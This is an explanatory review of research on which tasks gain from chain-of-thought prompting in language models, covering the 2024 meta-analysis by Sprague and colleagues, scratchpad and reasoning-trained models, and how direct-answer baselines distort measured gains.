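# Which tasks gain from chain-of-thought, and what the pattern shows about how it works

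## Chain-of-thought, direct answers and the question about mechanism

Chain-of-thought is the series of steps a language model writes before its final answer, either in response to a prompt or as a result of training. A direct answer has no written steps before it. On many mathematics and logic problems, the same model gets far more answers right with chain-of-thought than with direct answers, but on many other kinds of question the difference is small. Researchers have different explanations for why the steps help. Some hold that the steps mainly store results the model needs later, as a person adding two long numbers writes down the carried digit. Others describe the steps as closer to thinking a question over. The uneven pattern of improvement is evidence about which explanation is right, though how much it can settle depends on what happens inside the model when it writes.

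### Tokens, forward passes and context

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the direct answer "1854" takes two tokens and the chain-of-thought "1856 minus 2 equals 1854" takes seven.

A language model produces each token by running its network once over the context, which is the user's question plus whatever the model has already written. This single run is called a forward pass. Most current language models are transformers, a network design in which every pass goes through the same fixed number of layers, and each layer performs a stage of calculation on the output of the layer before. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a model that must answer at once therefore cannot spend more layers on a hard problem than on an easy one.

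The new token then joins the context, and the next pass reads the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

where S<sub>0</sub> is the user's question, S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k new tokens, M is one forward pass and ⊕ means "append". The next pass receives S<sub>k+1</sub> and nothing else. Real systems do keep a cache of the network's internal values, but the cache only saves work, since the model could recompute the same values from the same tokens.

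Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. The obvious way to make progress is to write down partial results. But the person might also do several sums mentally and write only the last result, or use abbreviations nobody else could read, so the board need not be a full record of the work.

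A word problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how writing out steps can help a model reach the right answer. The task is to find how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model incorrectly gave 27 when it answered directly. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly gave 9.

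The 3 is an intermediate result, a value computed on the way to the answer and needed by a later step. To answer directly, the model has to get from the question to the total without writing the 3 down. When it writes out steps, an earlier pass has already put the 3 into the context, and only 3 + 6 remains. State is a broader term for all the information a process must carry from one step to the next to continue correctly. In column addition, the state is the digits found so far, the current carry and the place reached in the two numbers.

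### From scratchpads to "step by step"

Large models could write short programs but could not reliably predict what those programs would output, and the 2020 model GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. So Nye and colleagues trained models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8, and then the answer, 86.

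Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned the task with the scratchpad, while models trained on bare sums failed even at the largest size tested, one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the bare-sum models failed completely, while larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones. A model with 137 billion parameters went from 8.8% to 20.1% correct on evaluating polynomials after seeing four examples with working. But when Nye and colleagues trained on only 374 tasks from a collection of human-written Python programs, the model that predicted outputs directly got 10% right and the scratchpad model got 5%.

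Wei and colleagues then used prompting instead of training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, the steps and the answer, where ordinary prompting would show only questions and answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried from two families, OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with ordinary prompting. On problems that take a single operation to solve, the worked examples raised accuracy very little or lowered it.

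Even the worked examples were unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model first wrote its steps, and then a second prompt gave it the question and those steps, followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The loop described above is easy to see here, because the model's steps become part of the input from which it produces the answer.

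### From prompted steps to trained ones

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned. Developers later began to train models to write long reasoning before they answer, and these are called reasoning-trained models. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs similar to those that scored well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early and prominent reasoning-trained model, o1, whose accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning when answering.

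*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the developers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and for the required format, which put the reasoning before the answer. Training then favoured attempts that scored above the average for that question. The developers showed the model no examples of good reasoning and did not score the content of its reasoning.

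During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training for the released model, DeepSeek-R1.

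Many models now write such reasoning whether or not anyone asks for it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and users cannot turn it off in several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI states in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests that set reasoning to "none". Google's *Gemini thinking* lists a dozen models, all with reasoning on by default except the small, older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

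Users of these commercial models do not see the raw reasoning either. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens. Anyone who wants to test how deleting or altering a step changes the answer therefore needs a model that exposes its full output.

### What a gain measures

The gain from chain-of-thought is a difference between two conditions:

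gain = accuracy with chain-of-thought − accuracy with a direct answer

The unit is the percentage point. With the step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (a model from 2022) went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a gain of 30.3 points, even though its accuracy almost quadrupled. Here are its results on eight of the twelve datasets that Kojima and colleagues used:

| Dataset | Task | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
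|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems with several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| Last Letter | Join the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | Track three objects through a series of swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
| SingleEq | Easier arithmetic word problems | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
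| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 |
| AddSub | Easier addition and subtraction problems | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

These results already show something like the later pattern. SingleEq and AddSub are also arithmetic sets, but Kojima and colleagues describe them as not needing multi-step calculation, and the gains on them were small or negative. SVAMP fits the pattern less well, because they class it as multi-step but accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Accuracy fell on CommonsenseQA, although they found that many of the written steps were logically sound or contained only mistakes a person might make.

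The gain from chain-of-thought is the difference between chain-of-thought accuracy and direct-answer accuracy, so a change in either one can change it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, one wording of the cue that asks for the final answer gave 12.7% accuracy for direct answers and 54.8% with chain-of-thought, an apparent gain of 42.1 points. With the plainer cue "The answer is", accuracy went from 54.3% to 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Chain-of-thought accuracy barely differed between the two cues. Guessing would score far above 12.7% on yes-or-no questions, so the low score was probably due to the form of the replies. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models also often write out steps when asked for the answer alone, which lowers the measured gain.

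Some of the best-known figures about reasoning are not gains in this sense, because they don't isolate the effect of writing steps. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o, but the two models were also trained differently. The rise in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score has the same limitation, because it was measured between the model before training and the model after.

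### Three readings of why the steps help

On the stored-results reading, written steps help mainly by holding intermediate results and state for later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) says the tokens act like variables, the named places where a program stores a value for later use. In the apple problem, the 3 has to be there for the model to read, but the words around it could be different or missing as long as the model can still use the value.

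On the added-computation reading, steps help because each extra token brings another forward pass, whatever the token's content. The model can use those passes to work on the problem even if none of the work appears in the text. One way to test this is to replace the steps before the answer with filler unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots. If extra processing is the only reason steps help, the dots should help about as much as the real steps.

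The deliberation reading is that the model uses the steps to weigh considerations, revise and settle a question. Developers describe their products in similar terms. OpenAI compared o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before responding to a difficult question, and wrote that the model learns to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails. Anthropic describes Claude as trying approaches and abandoning those that do not hold up. The apple problem is a poor illustration of this reading because it contains nothing to weigh. A better example would be a model that drafts a proof, notices a gap and starts again, or one that weighs two duties against each other before giving advice.

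The explanations can overlap. Nye and colleagues listed both extra processing time and stored state among the advantages of a scratchpad, and a model comparing two options would presumably need to store both. The disagreement is over which explanation accounts for most of the gain, and on which tasks.

### The argument from the pattern

The argument for the stored-results reading starts from a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, in which Sprague and colleagues found large gains from chain-of-thought mainly on mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks. A task is symbolic if there is a natural, agreed formal system in which a person could write the problem down and solve it. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, but working out where on a river one could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not, because there is no agreed formal system for rivers and cups.

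In plain words, the argument then goes as follows:

1. Chain-of-thought raises accuracy a lot on multi-step symbolic tasks and little on most others.
2. Multi-step symbolic tasks are the ones in which a later step needs the exact result of an earlier one, and a single forward pass has room for only so many steps.
3. Written steps put those results into the context, where later passes can read them.
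4. So supplying intermediate results and state is what the steps do.

Sprague and colleagues conclude only that the written steps mostly help a model carry out a symbolic procedure once it has set the problem up. The contrast with deliberation needs a further argument. People often stop to think about questions that involve no calculation, such as what someone meant by a remark or which of two imperfect options to take. On this argument, if written steps worked by letting a model think in that broader sense, they should also raise accuracy on such questions, but mostly they do not.

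## Which tasks gain, according to the 2024 meta-analysis

The claim that the gains fall mainly on multi-step symbolic tasks rests largely on one paper, which Sprague and colleagues posted as a preprint in September 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They reviewed other researchers' published results, then ran their own experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and none is reasoning-trained, so the results cover only the effect of prompting that generation of models to write out steps.

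### Earlier hints

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already written in an appendix that chain-of-thought seemed to help most when the task was hard and needed several steps, the model was large, and larger models did little better than smaller ones with ordinary prompting. They left tasks such as translation for later work.

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of tasks in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. From BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they selected 23 on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. They also excluded tasks with few examples, many subtasks or answers that are hard to mark automatically, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). The selection, called BIG-Bench Hard, became a standard test. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) classes about half of its tasks as "algorithmic",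 meaning that an exact procedure solves them, such as evaluating a true/false formula or working out the order of a few objects from clues. The rest are more ordinary language tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. With chain-of-thought, Google's PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024).

The split predicted the gains only roughly. *Reprompting* (2023) lists Logical Deduction, Geometric Shapes and Temporal Sequences as tasks that benefit substantially, and Movie Recommendation, Formal Fallacies and Word Sorting as tasks with little or inconsistent benefit. Movie Recommendation fits the split, but the other two don't, because checking an argument for validity is logic and sorting words alphabetically is highly algorithmic. Some of the tasks also have shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, three line-drawing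 commands always mean "triangle" (*BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, 2025), so a model can get some answers right without working out the shape.

### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues screened 4,642 papers from the 2024 editions of ICLR and two language-processing conferences, NAACL and EACL. Of these, 516 mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. They checked those by hand and kept the 110 that compared it with direct answers on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They left out models trained on written reasoning, systems with outside tools, and methods that generate several chains and pick among them. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one for each condition.

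They then sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without looking at how well models did. Otherwise they could easily have labelled tasks "symbolic" just because chain-of-thought helped on them.

The mean gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Average accuracy over these three categories rose from 45.5% with direct answers to 56.9% with chain-of-thought. Over all the other categories together, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point difference as a success for chain-of-thought, because writing the steps also uses more computation.

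Some tasks outside the three leading categories also gained a lot, and BIG-Bench Hard gained most. Sprague and colleagues argue that several of these tasks contain logic or arithmetic. That may be right, but they made this argument after seeing the results, so these cases support the pattern less than the tasks they sorted beforehand. They don't make this argument for other exceptions, including ScienceQA (school science questions), a private dataset for rating dialogues, a test of what a speaker is committed to believing, and a task in which models state how confident they are.

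### The experiments on 20 datasets

Published results come from many laboratories with different prompts, so Sprague and colleagues also ran every model themselves. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for an immediate answer. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Category | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
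| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" is their name for questions that rely on everyday knowledge and language but take more than a simple inference.

The paper gives gains as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its full results include slightly larger gains, 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o mini on MATH. Across all 14 models, the average gain is about 52 points on GSM8K and 28 on MATH. Average scores fall by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.4 on reading passages from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

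The choice of prompt made little difference. Four wordings of the step-by-step prompt gave similar accuracy on seven datasets, though this comparison covered only one small model. Worked examples in the prompt changed the size of some gains but almost never changed which datasets gained.

The gains in the bottom three rows are small enough that some could be luck. Sprague and colleagues had 13 datasets in those categories and 14 models, so there were 182 comparisons to check. For each one they used bootstrapping, which redraws the questions at random many times to see how easily a gain of that size could come from the particular questions in the test. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 182 comparisons, that threshold would let through about nine false results even if chain-of-thought never had any effect. The Bonferroni correction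 deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 182 ≈ 0.00027

Fifty-nine comparisons, or 32%, passed the stricter threshold. Twenty-six of them were on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and its harder version, MMLU Pro. Ten models improved on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, a set of long stories with questions that take several steps. So there were real gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks. There may have been more than 59 such gains, because a threshold this strict misses many small effects.

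### The equals sign

Most MMLU questions test knowledge, so it is not obvious why chain-of-thought should help on MMLU. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in a question and in the model's written steps, when chain-of-thought would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They found that checking only whether the question or the steps contained "=" worked as well as the whole classifier.

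For example, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points, of which 2.4 came from questions with an equals sign and 1.8 from the rest. Only 10.3% of questions had an equals sign, so accuracy on those questions rose by about 23 points (2.4 / 0.103), compared with about 2 points on the others. On MMLU Pro, where 44.1% of questions had an equals sign, the same calculation gives gains of about 39 points on those questions and 1 point on the others.

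The best-known figure from this analysis is that up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. That share varied widely across the 14 models, with a median of about 62%. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. The 94% is also a share of a small gain, only 1.9 points. MMLU Pro, the harder test, gives better evidence that the gain comes from questions with an equals sign, because gains there were larger and the shares ran from 51% to 98%, with a median of about 89%.

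An equals sign predicts gains from chain-of-thought better than the subject label does, but it's less clear what it indicates. For example, chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.0% to 67.8% on MMLU Pro's business questions, many of which involve calculation. But an equals sign usually comes with both mathematics and several steps of working, so we can't tell from it which of the two matters. Whether one appears also depends partly on the model, because a model that solves a problem in words may never write one.

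One way to separate the two is to stay within mathematics and vary the number of steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did this with three models from 2024, after registering the hypotheses in advance. For GSM8K, the measure was the number of calculations in the solution. Qwen-2.5-32B did as follows:

| Calculations needed | Problems | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
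|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 | +43.7 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 | +41.0 |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 | +73.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 | +85.8 |

As the number of steps increased, direct answers became much less accurate, while accuracy with chain-of-thought hardly changed. Kurtulush found a similar decline on MATH, from 45.5% to 15.4%, but measured steps by a rough count of equations. All of these problems are mathematical, so the number of steps must matter independently of the subject.

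The top row is harder to explain, because chain-of-thought added 43.7 points on problems with one calculation, which have no intermediate result to store. The count of calculations may leave out other work the model has to do, such as finding the right numbers in the story. There were also only 48 such problems, and an older model gained almost nothing on one-step problems from the easy arithmetic sets that Kojima and colleagues used. Still, for now this row counts against explaining the whole gain by stored results.

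### What counts as symbolic

The reverse test is a task with several steps and no mathematics, and here the definition of "symbolic" starts to matter. Sprague and colleagues write it with two functions. Given a question q, a function f turns it into an expression S in a formal language, and a solver derives the answer from S:

S = f(q), answer = solve(S)

For a word problem, S might be a short program and the solver a computer that runs it. Almost any question could be translated into some formal language with enough effort, so the definition excludes tasks mainly by requiring a "natural" and agreed system. Whether a system meets that requirement is a matter of judgement, so Sprague and colleagues describe a spectrum with "semi-symbolic" tasks in the middle.

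These are the mean gains over the 14 models on some clear cases and some hard ones, calculated from the accuracies in the paper:

| Dataset | Task | Category in the paper | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Mathematical | +52.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed algorithmic and language tasks | Symbolic | +15.3 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | Find the culprit in a long story | Soft reasoning | about +10 |
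| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that combine facts | Commonsense | +4.3 |
| LSAT logic games | Arrange people or events under rules | Soft reasoning | +2.1 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Mathematical | +0.1 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that chain several facts | Soft reasoning | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Commonsense | −1.3 |
| MuSR, team allocation | Assign people to jobs | Soft reasoning | −2.6 |

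**Navigate**, a BIG-Bench Hard task, gives a list of moves and asks whether a walker who follows them ends up back at the start. Its subject is spatial reasoning, but solving it means counting steps and tracking a position and a direction, which can be written as coordinates. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) groups it with the algorithmic tasks for a similar reason. If Navigate counts as symbolic, the boundary depends on the procedure that solves a task, not on its subject. This fits the stored-results reading well, since the walker's position is an intermediate result that has to be kept after each move.

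On **the murder mysteries**, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6%. The murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is easy to apply. The harder part is reading a long story and deciding, for example, whether an old quarrel amounts to a motive, and there is no agreed formal system for that. The gain could come from recording three findings for each suspect or from considering each one more carefully, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. This case therefore makes the boundary between tasks with a formal system and tasks without one gradual, and it is one of the better cases for the deliberation reading.

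On the team allocation stories from the same dataset, by contrast, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy for 10 of the 14 models. When the prompt included one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 54.4% with direct answers and 90.0% with chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step is complex and that the example clarifies it. Even with the example, two Qwen models lost 6.8 and 10.4 points. Whether a task gains seems to depend partly on whether the model has a workable procedure for it, which can't be determined from the task's definition alone.

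**StrategyQA** contains questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which require knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, then comparing the dates. Its makers designed it so that breaking a question into parts would help. But chain-of-thought raised scores by only 4.3 points on average, and GPT-4o's score fell by one point. Sprague and colleagues explain that the questions take several steps, but none is difficult to carry out. On their view, the definition needs another condition, that a task's steps be laborious as well as numerous.

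Moral Scenarios, a part of MMLU, was among the exceptions in the literature review. Each question describes two unrelated situations and asks in which of them someone did something clearly wrong, so each option is a pair of verdicts. Sprague and colleagues see this as a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. This is fair as a point about the format, because a model that writes down its first verdict can then work on only the second. But if combining two verdicts makes a task symbolic, then so does joining any two questions, and the definition covers far too much. It seems better to say that the judgements are not symbolic and that the format adds a small need to store the first verdict.

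**MuSiQue** fits the argument from the pattern least well. Its questions have several parts, and the answer to one part is needed to ask the next. A question of this type might be "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" The country is an intermediate result, like the 3 in the apple problem, and Sprague and colleagues call the dataset semi-symbolic. Yet the models did slightly worse with chain-of-thought on average, and Qwen 2 72B lost 12.7 points. The result does not seem to be peculiar to MuSiQue. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, a similar dataset whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

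So a task can need an intermediate result and still not gain from chain-of-thought. The stored-results reading can still hold if two or three lookups fit inside a single forward pass, because the model then doesn't need to write the country down. This is plausible and agrees with the explanation of StrategyQA. But the reading's prediction then depends on how much a model can do in one pass, and for most tasks nobody has measured that beforehand.

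The LSAT logic games also fit poorly in their category. In one, for example, the task is to schedule students' reports under a set of rules. The paper lists the games under soft reasoning, but they are natural problems for formal logic and should count as symbolic by the paper's own definition. The gain was small because the models did badly with or without chain-of-thought. The best score with it was 38.3%, where guessing gives 20%. In a response that the paper prints, Llama 3.1 70B misreads the rule that Tuesday is the only day George can report as a rule that he must report on Tuesday, and written steps can't help much after that kind of mistake.

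The GPQA result is probably a failed measurement. All 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 18% and 29% both with and without chain-of-thought, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models that differ so much in ability should not score about the same, so I suspect a fault in the setup explains the result better than the difficulty of the questions does. Without GPQA, the mean gain in the mathematical category would be about 37 points.

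### Limits of the sample

The review covers three conferences in one year, and its search would miss papers that use another name for chain-of-thought, such as "scratchpad". Researchers also tend to report chain-of-thought on tasks where they expect it to help, so the gain of 0.7 points in the other categories may overstate the gain on such tasks in general.

The 20 datasets leave out some kinds of task, notably programming and most long-range planning. Kurtulush found mixed results on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, even though programming languages are formal systems. Chain-of-thought raised scores by 23.2 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 9.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered them by 28.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The comparison is imperfect because a program written directly is already a series of steps. The datasets also leave out learning a task from examples in the prompt, where Zheng et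 al. (2025) report in *The Curse of CoT* that chain-of-thought does relatively badly.

The categories also differ in answer format, but this cannot explain most of the difference in their gains. Twelve of the 20 datasets are multiple-choice, including nearly all the commonsense and knowledge sets, while GSM8K and MATH ask for a short answer. Guessing scores between 20% and 50% on most multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on GSM8K, so mathematics has more room to gain. But every MMLU Pro question is multiple-choice, and GPT-4o still gained about 39 points on the equals-sign questions and about 1 on the others. Scores on MuSiQue, which asks for short answers, did not improve.

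Sprague and colleagues also tried one dataset with long free-form answers, BiGGen Bench, and asked models to plan each answer before writing it. A second model then graded only the answers, not the plans. Planning improved the scores only mildly, but a long answer can contain reasoning of its own, so this result is weak evidence about answers with no steps at all.

Ceiling effects are a more serious problem for some datasets. GPT-4o answered 98.1% of the ARC-Easy science questions correctly without steps, so it could gain at most 1.9 points. It gained 0.8, a large fraction of that. Kurtulush found direct accuracy of 82% to 95% on the harder ARC-Challenge and warned that models may have seen the questions in training. We can learn little from such high scores about whether steps would help on harder questions of the same kind. Ceilings can't explain the results on MuSiQue, however, where direct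 accuracy was mostly between 55% and 72%, or on team allocation, where it was mostly lower.

Memorised answers could also distort the mathematics results by raising direct accuracy, which would make the gain look smaller. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with changed names and numbers. The three models gained 59.8 to 65.4 points on the new versions and 53.9 to 68.0 on the originals, so memorisation seems to have had little influence.

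Chain-of-thought also uses much more computation than direct answering. Sprague and colleagues say that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts. They make this point about the small gains, but it applies to the large ones too. Kurtulush concedes that extra computation could explain such findings equally well, since a model that writes down its results also runs more forward passes.

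On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,086 characters before its answer and lost 0.8 points. On GSM8K, it wrote a similar amount, 1,035 characters, and gained 37.0 points. This counts against the idea that more processing helps with any question, but arithmetic may still need the extra processing while everyday knowledge does not.

Finally, some direct-answer scores were lower than guessing would produce. On the easier deductive questions in ContextHub, a logic dataset with three possible answers, Llama 2 7B scored 8.3% when answering directly and 47.7% with chain-of-thought. Guessing would score about 33%, so much of the 39.4-point gain must come from a bad baseline rather than better logic.

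## How the gain is measured and whether the pattern holds in newer models

Models often write out steps even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. The direct-answer score then includes some of the benefit of chain-of-thought, so the comparison makes chain-of-thought look less useful than it is.

Researchers get direct answers in two ways. For a requested baseline, the prompt asks for the answer alone, which the model can ignore. For a forced baseline, the researcher starts the reply with the first part of the answer and lets the model add only a few words, leaving no room for reasoning steps. Ariel and colleagues found that only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined constrained the direct answer. In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues also asked for an immediate answer without forcing one.

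### Hidden reasoning in direct answers

To see how much the choice of baseline matters, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500, a selection of competition problems. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

- with the prompt "Let's think step by step";
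- with a request for the final answer without any working;
- with a forced answer, limited to 16 tokens after the opening.

Wording can shift accuracy, so they ran every condition with 24 prompt templates drawn at random.

One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. The model's forced answer was "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the answer is just 3/2. When the prompt requested the final answer without working, the same model still wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule for dividing by a fraction, and ended with 3/2.

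This was common. The table counts a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. The last column gives the share of model pairs in which changing the baseline changed which model gained more.

| Benchmark | Long requested answers (%) | Long answers that contain a reasoning step (%) | Pairs of models that change order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 63 | 20 |
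| MATH-500 | 43 | 68 | 21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32 | 44 | 18 |

The middle column comes from a language model's ratings of a sample of 2,525 answers. These ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the two raters' agreed with each other. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step.

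On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models and did not follow model size. It was 27% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 41% for one with 70 billion, and 0% for the largest Mistral model. Forbidding working "under any circumstances" helped only partly, as models still wrote long answers a third of the time. Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings of the request.

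The long answers were also much more accurate. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were about as accurate as forced ones.

This suggests a simple correction. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F accuracy with forced answers, R accuracy with requested answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones score like forced answers, then

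R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain over the requested baseline is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

For example, Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and it was still the most accurate of their 36 models on both mathematics sets. On MATH-500, it gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over its forced answers but only 2.7 over its requested ones. Since 79% of its requested answers were long, the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points over the requested baseline. This is close to the measured gain, so the long answers explain most of the difference between 16.0 and 2.7. On GSM8K, where 76% of its requested answers were long, the same calculation gives 6.1 × (1 − 0.76) = 1.5 points, and the measured gain was 1.4.

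Qwen4-Max used written steps in most of its "direct" answers, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't show that the best models no longer need them for mathematics.

Forcing an answer by starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how the model answers, and this clearly happened with one model in the study. But forcing doesn't seem to lower accuracy in general. For the median model, forced answers scored 0.1 points higher than short requested answers on MATH-500 and 3.4 points higher on GSM8K.

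### What this means for published gains

If the models in Sprague and colleagues' experiments also wrote out steps in their direct answers, the published gains in mathematics are too small. This is an inference, because Ariel and colleagues did not repeat those experiments. Sprague and colleagues found an average gain of about 28 points on MATH. By the formula, if a fifth of the direct answers had been long, the gain over forced answers would be roughly 28 / 0.8 = 35 points.

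Reasoning hidden in the direct answers probably did not create the contrast between mathematics and other subjects. Correcting for it means dividing the measured gain by 1 − w, where w is the share of direct answers that contain reasoning. A gain near zero stays near zero unless w is close to 1. The average gain of 0.9 points on commonsense questions, for example, would become 1.1 if a fifth of the direct answers contained reasoning, 1.8 if half did, and 9 only if 90% did. So the correction would most likely widen the gap between mathematics and commonsense.

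However, Ariel and colleagues included no commonsense benchmark, so we can't tell from their study how often models reason in direct answers to commonsense questions. The closest test is HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages. The formula failed there because many answers are long names, which made length a poor sign of reasoning. Still, reasoning was rare, appearing in only 6% of answers of up to 64 tokens, and very few answers were longer. Hidden reasoning therefore can't be the main reason chain-of-thought adds so little on this kind of question.

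The baseline also affects conclusions about which models benefit. On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were 10 points more accurate than another's gained about 11 points more from chain-of-thought. With requested answers, a model with the same 10-point advantage gained only 0.3 points more. A requested baseline can therefore make it look as if capable models gain little more from chain-of-thought than weak ones do.

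The wording of a prompt affects accuracy even when the model writes nothing before its answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, asked 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. Compared with simply asking for a direct answer, this raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B went from 19.8% to 28.7% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, but only from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K. The justification came too late to influence the answer, so the instruction itself must have caused the gains.

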